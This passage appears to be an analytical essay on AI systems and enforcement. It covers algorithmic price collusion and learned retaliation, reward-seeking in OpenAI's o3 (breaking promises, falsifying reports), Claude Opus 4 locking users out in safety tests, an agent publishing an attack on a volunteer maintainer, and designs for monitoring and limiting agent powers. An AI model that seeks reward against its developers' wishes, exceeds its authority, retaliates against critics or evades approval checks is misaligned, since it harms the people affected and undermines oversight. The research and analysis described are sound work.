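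*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six governments developed and used particular AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and policing systems in China and Russia. Features that can support repression appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. Law enforcement used data that other agencies had collected for administration, and human oversight failed because users didn't follow the rules for it. Six hand-picked cases can't show how common these problems are, and the secrecy around such systems leaves gaps in the record.

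One of the six, Israel's Lavender, shows how weak a human veto can be. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is only a database and that analysts must check every target independently. If the officers' account is right, they could still refuse a target but had almost no time to find a reason to.

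### Could the machines refuse?

AI could preserve the old limit if it refused orders that a decent soldier would refuse. Anthropic tries to train its AI, Claude, to do this using *Claude's Constitution*, a document it published in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith observe that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. They want Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

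To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether its holder gained it fairly and acts openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can check it. The document absolutely forbids help with the most severe and flagrant power grabs and leaves most other cases to Claude's judgment. It generally favours declining or raising concerns over more drastic action. A machine that followed it would refuse to fire on a crowd, but it wouldn't go on to join the protesters the way some human soldiers have.

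Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents in different legal roles to share a few underlying models, so their decisions may be highly correlated. If one copy refused an unlawful order, thousands of others probably would too, without the hesitation that kept most of the men at Józefów from refusing. But if someone trained the refusal out of the model, every copy might obey such orders.

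A developer can change a model's values more easily than a government can change a general's mind. The Chinese army could imprison Xu but couldn't alter his opinion. Askell and Carlsmith give Claude's support for human oversight priority over its other ethical values, because a model trained with the wrong values might refuse to let anyone correct it. That risk is a good reason for caution while training remains unreliable. But the priority also means Claude can decline an order but shouldn't resist legitimate efforts to correct it, so its refusals depend on who controls its training.

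Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the constitution's seriousness but objects to leaving this role to a company. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company told TIME magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The comparison with a soldier who refuses to fire may therefore not apply to the models the military uses. Abiri also argues that the public should help decide what AI refuses to do. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a model, and only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own.

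In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. According to press reports that Abiri cites, American forces were still using Claude in March to help identify targets in Iran, because it was too deeply built into their systems to remove quickly. Abiri argues that the resistance came from Anthropic's executives and its contract, and that Claude's training to refuse played no part.

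Public control also has a weakness. A legislature could require AI to refuse illegal orders, but a ruler who had already taken control of the legislature could forbid such refusals. The company's rule would then help only if the company could withstand the government.

### Would autonomous AI make autocrats less secure?

Some of the same facts suggest that an autocrat would be foolish to automate repression. An army of people is hard to take over, because a plotter has to win over many officers without being betrayed by any of them. A plotter who hacked an army of machines, or had secretly built the machines to be loyal to him, might gain control of the whole army at once. The ruler would still depend on the people who build and maintain the software, and each of them would be more dangerous than any of Myerson's captains. Davidson and colleagues add that the machines might have hidden aims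 of their own, and could then help with a coup and later take power themselves.

Automation could also leave a ruler badly informed. Officials who stall and citizens who complain reveal which policies people hate. In a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that machine learning can mislead autocrats by reinforcing their assumptions. The political scientist Eddie Yang found that censorship software became less accurate when its training data came from a more heavily censored environment, because frightened people hide what they think. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people revealed their real opinions.

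These dangers give a cautious ruler good reasons to keep human soldiers, or to buy weapons from several suppliers who distrust one another. They are much weaker reasons to avoid automating surveillance, tax collection or censorship, since the software for those tasks can't overthrow a ruler by force on its own. A ruler's insecurity doesn't necessarily help the population either, because anyone who seized control of the machines would also have an army that couldn't refuse orders.

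### When a successor inherits the system

A well-meaning government can make abuse easier for whoever replaces it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a government that automates its administration to save money and may then lose power to an autocrat. Because AI gives uncertain answers, agencies have to add fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records before they can defend the AI's decisions in court. These form a check that passes a proposed action or flags it for delay, revision or rejection.

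The law is unclear about many actions, and a new leader can exploit this by trial and error. The leader's staff draft a policy that would hurt opponents, see whether the system flags it, reword it and try again until it passes. In a traditional agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

If we ignore abuses that don't use the automated system, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

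$$P = 1 - (1 - \rho\psi)^{MN}$$

Here ρ is the chance that a draft passes and could do serious damage, ψ is the chance that the policy survives legal challenges long enough to matter, *M* is the number of drafts the leader can try at each decision point, and *N* is the number of decision points. Suppose ρ is only 1 in 100.

| Situation | Decision points | Drafts at each | Chance a harmful policy lasts | Chance of at least one success |
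|---|---|---|---|---|
| One automated decision point | 1 | 20 | 50% | 9.5% |
| Ten automated decision points | 10 | 20 | 50% | 63% |
| Ten, with a limit on drafts | 10 | 5 | 50% | 22% |
| Ten, with faster courts | 10 | 20 | 10% | 18% |

Each new use of the system may look harmless by itself, but the leader needs only one success. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Peterson warns that the risk could be higher if agencies share software, because a trick that works in one may work in the others.

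Standard procedures also make blatant violations easier to catch, so adding more of them can either lower or raise the overall danger. Suppose moderate standardisation cuts an autocrat's chance of getting away with open abuse from 50 to 20 per cent, but raises the chance of succeeding through approved procedures from 10 to 20 per cent. The overall danger falls from 55 to 36 per cent. If further standardisation changes those chances to 15 and 40 per cent, the danger rises to 49 per cent. Peterson distinguishes better records, which help outsiders find abuse, from more predictable criteria, which are easier for insiders to get around. Reforms often combine the two.

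Pressure to cut costs can lead a government to take on serious risk, even if no safeguard gets weaker. A later democratic government may then repair only part of the system because rebuilding all of it would be too expensive.

The model has no supporting data, and its conclusions depend on its assumptions. For example, the danger from further standardisation can disappear if clearer rules shrink the grey area quickly enough. People have also always found ways around paper rulebooks. Peterson suggests looking at what happens after a change of government. If the model is right, more automated agencies should see more contested policies that still pass every procedural check.

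### When nobody can get away with breaking the law

Automated enforcement could also weaken refusal by ordinary citizens. Police today miss most minor offences because they have too few officers. Kolt considers what would happen if AI agents found and penalised even the smallest breach, which lawyers call perfect enforcement. People could lose the ability to resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and anyone who tried to challenge a law might be penalised before a court or the public had heard their case.

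The American civil rights movement shows that disobedience can work even when it is punished. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks and other Black women who refused to give up their bus seats in 1955. The arrests drew attention to the law, and several women who had defied the seating rules brought the case that overturned bus segregation. Strict enforcement can even help reformers. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that nothing got bad laws repealed as effectively as enforcing them strictly. His argument is plausible where the people a law harms can vote to repeal it, but few Black people in Alabama could vote in 1955.

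Many other laws have changed partly because people broke them in private without being caught. Voters who know a gay couple or a cannabis user can see whether the behaviour does any harm. If software had always punished the behaviour, or made it impossible, fewer people would have had that evidence. But the same software could catch more drunk drivers and tax cheats, whose freedom to break the law helps nobody else. The case against perfect enforcement is therefore strongest for laws that people seriously dispute.

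Speed may matter even more than certainty. The Montgomery protesters boycotted the buses for over a year and got to work in car pools. A state judge banned the car pools on 13 November 1956, the same day the Supreme Court ruled that bus segregation was unconstitutional. An automated system that could disable cars or freeze the organisers' bank accounts might have stopped the boycott in the first week.

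## Software that learns to punish without being told to

Amazon designed its price penalties, and officials in Michigan wrote the rule that treated a missing reply as fraud. Software can also start to retaliate without being given a rule to do so. An optimizer that deals repeatedly with the same competitors or customers may learn to take actions that hurt them now because those actions raise its own score later.

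Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price every week. If both choose high, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it earns 13 and the other earns 3. If both choose low, each earns 6. In a single week, a shop always earns more by choosing the low price. But if both shops respond to any undercutting by charging the low price for one week and then returning to the high price, the shop that undercuts gains 3 in the first week and loses 4 in the second, so it does better to keep its price high.

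The other shop also earns more by retaliating. If its rival is going to charge the low price for another week, the shop earns 6 by matching that price and only 3 by keeping its own price high. A program that tries different prices and keeps whatever earns most could settle into this pattern without any concept of punishment.

### Two pricing programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this happens. In their simulated market, two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 each and set their prices at the same moment in every period. The share of shoppers who buy from firm *i* is

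$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator stands for shoppers who buy nothing. If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

A firm can make a modest gain by undercutting its rival. If both firms charge 1.78, each sells to 41 per cent of shoppers and earns 0.32 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.60, it sells to 59 per cent and earns 0.36, while the other's profit falls to 0.22.

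Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a score. The program can choose from 15 prices and remembers only the last pair of prices, so it can find itself in 225 situations. It keeps a table with an entry for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

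$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\pi + \delta \max Q'\right)$$

Here π is the profit in that period and max *Q*′ is the highest entry for the new situation. In the main experiment, α, the weight on new experience, was 0.15, and δ, the weight on the next period's value, was 0.95.

Suppose the entry for undercutting is 6.0. The program undercuts and earns 0.36, but its best entry in the resulting situation is only 5.5. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 5.5), or about 5.94. The price cut raised this period's profit but led to a worse situation, so the program becomes slightly less likely to repeat it. The programs also chose prices at random, nearly always at first, with the share gradually falling to about 14 per cent after 500,000 periods.

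Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs until neither program in a pair had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. On average, the pairs captured 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing firms. The figure stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when they varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

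To see what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it play normally again. The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

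The programs set almost competitive prices when retaliation could not work. Programs without memory, which could not react to a price cut, made only modest extra profits. When programs valued the next period's profit at only 0.35 times the current period's, their extra profit fell to 16 per cent of what a monopoly would have gained. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

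### Is it really punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the pattern but dispute what it means. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off the programs' learning, and ran further tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rival lowers its price after a forced price cut | 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Rival lowers its price after a forced price *rise* | 960 of 1,024 pairs |
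| A one-period price cut loses money | 946 of 1,024 pairs |
| At least one program could earn more with a different strategy | 1,023 of 1,024 pairs |
| Program undercuts a rival that will then punish it for ever | 1,577 of 2,048 programs |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the punishment theory. A firm that raises its price helps its rival, yet the rival responds as if attacked, a result two other economists, Epivent and Lambin, had already found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute this to the shape of the tables. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the pair returns there after any disturbance. Even pairs whose tables were filled with random numbers returned to their old prices in 70 per cent of trials, though they took almost three times as long.

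Each program could also have earned 17.5 per cent more on average by planning ahead perfectly against its partner's fixed table. In this account, prices stayed high because neither program ever tried the more profitable deviations. The researchers wrote two real punishment rules by hand and both worked, so the tables were large enough to hold one.

Calvano and colleagues had a reason to think the pattern was strategic. After a small forced price cut, both programs dropped their prices further than the cut, which they thought made sense as punishment but not as a mechanical return to their usual prices. They had also found that in about half their pairs, each program was already making its best reply to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this check covered only single price changes, whereas theirs covered whole plans. Their programs also trained for a fixed time, rather than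 until they were stable as in the original experiment. In five pairs that they did train until stable, the possible gain shrank to 10.4 per cent.

Both studies found that the software learned to charge high prices and that a simple price cut usually backfired. But a response that follows generous moves as readily as hostile ones doesn't look much like a sanction. The experiments show that software can learn to hurt a rival that changes course, but they are weaker evidence that it learns to enforce a rule.

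### Slow learners and copies of themselves

With mid-range settings, the original programs took about 850,000 periods to stabilise, which would be eight years if each period lasted five minutes. No firm would wait that long, although the programs' profits began to rise much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but much of what a program learns applies only to its training partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained separately, their extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the monopoly gain. As the programs kept learning, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. In the 2026 study, learning was switched off, so the extra profit could not recover.

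Faster programs have since weakened the objection about time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer kind of reinforcement learning that can set any price instead of choosing from a short list. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, which is just under six months if each period lasts five minutes. In 36 per cent of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a program could usually gain by deviating, but typically by only a few hundredths of a per cent.

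Another objection is that the rivals are too simple and too alike. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices, and warns against treating every high price as collusion. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs performed worst when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

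The rival can also be a person. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning program trained in simulation learned much the same rule as the two shops above: cooperate, answer a price cut with one round of the competitive price, then cooperate again. The researchers froze that rule and used it in an experiment with human participants. A person facing it earned more by keeping prices high than by undercutting.

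### Petrol stations and language models

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station adjusted its prices. Stations without a local competitor earned no more after they apparently adopted the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

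We would expect this if programs learn to avoid undercutting each other. It doesn't show that they retaliate, because sales records contain only the prices the stations charged, not how a program would have responded if the other station had cut its price. The stations might also have bought software that quickly matches the other station's prices, which discourages discounts without any learning.

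Language models may not need long training in a particular market, because their general training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's. The agents soon charged more than competing firms would, without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. Some of their written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise the profits of a simulated vending machine, proposed to its competitors that they fix prices. This was an open agreement rather than learned retaliation, but it suggests that a capable agent can reason its way to a strategy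 that Q-learning finds only after thousands of trials.

### An agent that can punish its own judges

In all these markets, a program could hurt its rival only by lowering its own price, and the rival could hit back. An agent that can suspend people's accounts is in a stronger position, particularly if those people also decide how well it has done. The argument that such an agent might learn to punish its critics has four premises:

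1. Its developers train it towards a score.
2. Complaints from people lower that score.
3. The agent has an enforcement lever that can silence or deter complaints.
4. Nothing else makes using the lever costly.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. It starts each month with a score of 100 and loses a point for each complaint. The shop gets 50 complaints a month, 25 of them caused by a fault in the refund process. Five persistent customers make 20 of the 50. If the agent suspends those five for "abuse", their complaints stop, and another 10 disappear because other customers are now afraid to complain. The suspensions raise the agent's score by 30 points, while fixing the fault would raise it by 25.

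| What the agent does | Complaints | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Corrects the fault | 25 | 75 |
| Suspends the five customers | 20 | 80 |
| Suspends them, with a one-in-five chance per suspension of losing 10 points | 20 | 70 |

Training would favour the suspensions in the third row, even though the refund process is as bad as before. In the last row, an outside check removes the advantage of suspending. This is the deterrence condition applied to the agent instead of the people it controls.

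The first premise describes how developers train most leading models. There is some evidence for the second. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. But the model raised its ratings by pleasing people, which is usually easier than silencing them. The effect would also be weaker for an agent that isn't trained on complaints from its current job.

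Evidence for the third premise comes from systems that people designed. Few of the people accused of fraud in Michigan appealed, and Facebook users wrote less for a while after the software deleted a comment. A suspended customer may also lose the account they would need in order to complain.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the operator, and in many businesses it is false. The shop that uses the refund agent would lose five customers' purchases, and its managers might notice. But if the agent is scored only on complaints, the lost purchases don't affect its training.

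Even if all four premises are true, the agent still has to discover the strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that programs can miss large gains because they never try the right sequence of moves. Similarly, an agent that never suspends a critic during training is never rewarded for it. A model that reasons about how to raise its score could find the strategy much more easily, so it matters whether training produces models that reason this way.

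### Models that follow the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a model's answers. Researchers call a model that acts to get a high score a reward-seeker. It is hard to tell apart from a model that does what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

In July 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, its beliefs about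 the grader are driving its behaviour. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where *R* is how often the model does *f*. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. They chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, which have no right answer. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, which served as a control.

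They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

The researchers then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that contained no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to everyone. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four core tests and mixed in the other two.

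In another, higher-stakes experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
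| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version therefore mostly did what it believed would score well, even when it believed its developers wanted something else. A similar difference appeared in a test that gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports. The effect was also stronger in models that had learned to cheat on tests. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training.

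The results come mainly from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. Later work suggests that the effect isn't universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect when trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so the finding limits how far the original result generalises but doesn't overturn that result.

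The study supports a step that the argument about judges leaves out of its four premises. Some models act on their beliefs about what will raise their score, against the wishes of the people they work for. But the models in these tests could not punish anyone, and the judge was a program that no one could intimidate.

### How training might spread such a habit

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for studying questions such as why training would favour a habit as general as thinking about the grader. It breaks the growth of a trait during training into separate pressures that researchers can measure. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

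Simple arithmetic shows why variety in training tasks might matter. If a model makes a million practice attempts at one task, a trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could each earn rewards on every attempt. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each trick is useful in only 10,000 of them, while the habit is useful in all million. Training can therefore favor the habit even if it starts out rarer or helps a little less each time.

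An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the variety required by the same factor.

By the same logic, an agent that practised in hundreds of settings, each with some way to silence a critic, might learn a general habit of silencing critics, while an agent that practised in only one such setting might learn nothing that carries over. This is speculation, because neither the o3 study nor the December framework tested punishment. Practising in many settings could also teach the opposite habit, if treating people fairly scored well in most of them.

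### Lockouts in Anthropic's tests

AI agents have already acted against people, though the clearest cases so far provide little evidence about learned retaliation. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on the safety tests of its new model, Claude Opus 4. In some scenarios, the model discovered serious wrongdoing by the people it was working for. When it also had command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

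In one test, the model worked for an invented drug company and found plans to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the simulated user could intervene, it emailed a detailed accusation to the US Food and Drug Administration, copied to a news organisation. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with normal procedures.

These were test scenarios, and no real person lost access to anything. Nobody had appointed the model to enforce the rule, but its actions are better described as enforcement than retaliation, since the users had done nothing to it. Anthropic thought such intervention might be right in principle but warned that it could misfire if the model saw incomplete or misleading information. A model that detects a breach, judges it and imposes the sanction by itself could then cut off a real employee's access because of a file that an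 auditor would have quickly explained.

Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 with Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 with three other Claude models. The count covers many kinds of action, so it doesn't show how often the model locked people out. The tests were designed to provoke extreme behaviour, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

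### The agent that attacked a volunteer

A real case followed in February 2026, when an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. The change was meant to make the code slightly faster and, according to Willison (2026), was clearly the work of an AI. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down because the maintainers had reserved that task for human contributors, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains.

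The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, answered with a link to a 1,100-word blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In the post, it accused him of "gatekeeping" and insisted that nothing was wrong with the code, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh says the post also contained obvious fabrications. The agent later published an apology.

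The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying the agent was a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator said they had barely supervised it, and had neither asked for the attack nor read it before it appeared. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to let people or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had been added.

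Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator's direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is an activity log that, according to The Shamblog, shows the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. But nobody outside has seen the agent's full records, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. 404 Media also urges caution, because much of the supposedly remarkable AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, turned out to be human.

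If Shambaugh is right, this was retaliation. The post was framed in terms of prejudice and fairness, as if he had broken a rule, but the agent had a stake because he had reviewed and rejected its work. Claude had no such stake in the drug company test. In such cases it helps to ask whether the agent would have penalised the same conduct towards somebody else, and there is no sign that MJ Rathbun had been defending other rejected contributors.

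The case still isn't evidence that an agent learned to punish. As far as anyone knows, no training rewarded MJ Rathbun for attacking critics, and its combative instructions are a simpler explanation. The attack didn't benefit the agent either. It drew widespread criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", and within days the account was inactive. Shambaugh could reply in public because the agent could only attack him with a blog post. If it had been able to suspend his account on the site where he reviewed its code, he would have lost his say over its work and one of the places where he could complain.

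## Ways to keep deciding, enforcing and reviewing apart in AI agents

Companies will want to give some agents stronger powers than publishing a blog post, because an agent that runs a marketplace is of limited use if it can't stop a fraudster. Companies can still choose which sanctions the agent may impose by itself and who can undo them.

### One agent and four levers

In a hypothetical marketplace for bicycle parts, 10,000 sellers each make a profit of about 1,000 a week. An agent reads buyers' complaints, compares listings and tracks deliveries. It can warn sellers, delay their payments, suspend them or expel them.

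The agent needs to see a great deal of data, but that is no reason to let it do a great deal. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which limits the data a system can reach, from action control, which limits what it does at the moment it acts. For action control, the marketplace should ask how badly a mistaken sanction would hurt a seller and how much of the damage it could later repair. It can pay delayed money with interest, but it can't bring back the customers of someone it expelled a year ago. This is one reasonable assignment:

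| Lever | What the marketplace can repair | What the agent may do alone | What needs a human reviewer | What must wait for an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nearly everything | Send it | Counting it towards a heavier sanction | Nothing |
| Delayed payment | Most of the damage | Hold the money from a disputed order for three days | Holding it longer, or holding other payments | Keeping the money |
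| Suspension | Some of the damage | Suspend a seller for one day in any 30, if buyers are at immediate risk | Extending it to two weeks | Extending it further |
| Expulsion | Very little | Nothing | Proposing it | Carrying it out |

If nobody acts in time, the sanction ends, as the Wisconsin medical board's suspensions did. Michigan's software instead treated a claimant's silence as fraud. Here, the appeal body reads the file even if a seller doesn't contest a proposed expulsion within two weeks, because many wrongly punished people never appeal.

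Two buyers report that brake cables from the same shop have snapped. The agent protects other buyers right away by suspending the shop for a day, and it holds the money from both orders. A reviewer then contacts the owner, who shows that the cables came from one faulty batch, and the shop reopens without that batch. If the owner had no explanation, the reviewer could extend the suspension while an outside appeal body heard the case.

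The limit on suspensions has to apply to the whole month. A one-day suspension costs the seller about 143, so an agent that could impose one every other day could cost her about 2,000 in four weeks without asking anybody. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar evasion, in which a customer service agent that needs approval for large refunds issues several small credits instead. It proposes requiring approval for the effect, such as paying out money, whichever tool the agent uses. The marketplace could likewise cap the total income the agent can cost any seller in a month.

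The agent also needs a limit on how many sellers it can suspend. A fault like Discord's could suspend hundreds of shops in an hour, even if the agent was authorized to make each suspension. After 20 suspensions in an hour, the account system could block any more until a person has reviewed those 20.

### Who keeps the logs, changes the rules and stops the agent

An agent that holds the only record of its actions can hide its mistakes. The marketplace should send a copy of every entry to an outside auditor, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete entries.

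A hash chain is a common way to expose tampering with a log. Each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. In Tallam's test of 2,000 deletions, a chain alone exposed 88.2 per cent. It missed deletions at the end of the log because no later entry referred to the missing one. Those are the entries an agent would need to delete to hide something it had just done wrong. Certifying the latest entry at regular intervals as well exposed every deletion, so the auditor should record the latest code every few minutes.

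The agent may propose a new rule, but people should decide whether to adopt it, and their pay shouldn't depend on fees, penalties or complaint numbers. A new rule should apply only to conduct after its adoption. Each sanctioned seller should receive the kind of detailed notice that Germany now requires from Amazon. Complaints about the agent should go straight to the appeal body, through an address that sellers can use without a working account. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by suspending its critics, like the refund agent in the earlier example.

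Any manager on duty should be able to stop the agent by cancelling its credentials in the payment and account systems, which works whether or not the agent cooperates. Once it is stopped, the one-day suspensions it imposed expire by themselves, and reviewers take over the open cases. Restarting it should take two people, one of them from outside the team that runs it.

### Separate branches or one checkpoint?

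Several researchers have published designs for dividing an agent's powers. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, calls it a "logic monopoly" when an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. Ruan proposes three branches instead. One sets the limits of a task, another does the work, and a third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. The main example is a design for settling cross-border payments. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the proposal relies on NetX's blockchain and token.

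*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), from the same foundation, applies the idea to agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another. The agents can propose and vote on rules for their tasks, which code on a blockchain then enforces. They can set budgets, deadlines and quality standards, but they can't change how the system calculates their reputations. Software can freeze a suspicious agent immediately. A panel of at least five people then decides what to do, and members can't judge cases involving their own agents. Penalties fall on the agent's human owner, who can lose a deposit.

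The three branches are less separate than they appear. The panel that orders sanctions can also amend the constitution. Owners' forfeited deposits help fund "governance rewards", and under the default settings the treasury pays out almost twice what it takes in each month. Ruan and Zhang say that adjusting the settings would restore the balance, but raising penalties would be one tempting way to do that, and Thomas Bonham's judges had a similar interest in fining him.

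The design is also largely untested. Ruan and Zhang set out 23 hypotheses for an experiment with 200 agents, but the main runs were still in progress when they published, and they report only pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The planned experiment replaces the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules, so even good results would provide little evidence of how people would judge.

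*Towards Selection as Power*, a 2026 proposal by De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the bank Santander, argues that whoever chooses the options already controls much of the decision. If the marketplace agent offers its reviewer a choice between suspending a seller and expelling her, the reviewer may never consider asking her to correct a mislabelled product.

In one design, a program separate from the agent lists the options. The agent scores each one and must give reasons for and against it. Another program removes options that break fixed limits and picks among the rest partly by lottery, using random numbers that the agent can't see in advance.

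The design failed many of its own tests. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz gave it 15 tasks in three financial settings and tried five ways for the agent to push a favoured option. With every safeguard on, 45 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Across all configurations, exaggerating scores worked 83 per cent of the time, while trying to change the order of the options never worked. The researchers conclude that the agent can influence the outcome but can't guarantee it. That is generous, because by their index the most favoured option reached the final list in more than four runs out of five. Most combinations had only a few runs, which can inflate the index, and no human decision-makers took part.

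Tallam's five-plane architecture makes all decisions about an agent's actions at one checkpoint, which examines the agent's plan, its history and the chain of people and agents that gave it authority. The checkpoint can also pause an action, change it, narrow the agent's access or refer the case to a person. The four older systems, which control network connections, identities, devices and data, only carry out its decisions. Companies usually spread the checks across these systems, none of which examines the agent's whole plan. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and permission to email outsiders could then pass every check and still leak the file.

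The published tests used simulated agents and covered only the core program. In 5,000 random chains of delegation, no agent gained authority that the one above it lacked. An average decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds, so automated checks of this kind need not slow an agent down.

| Design | Failure it best addresses | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
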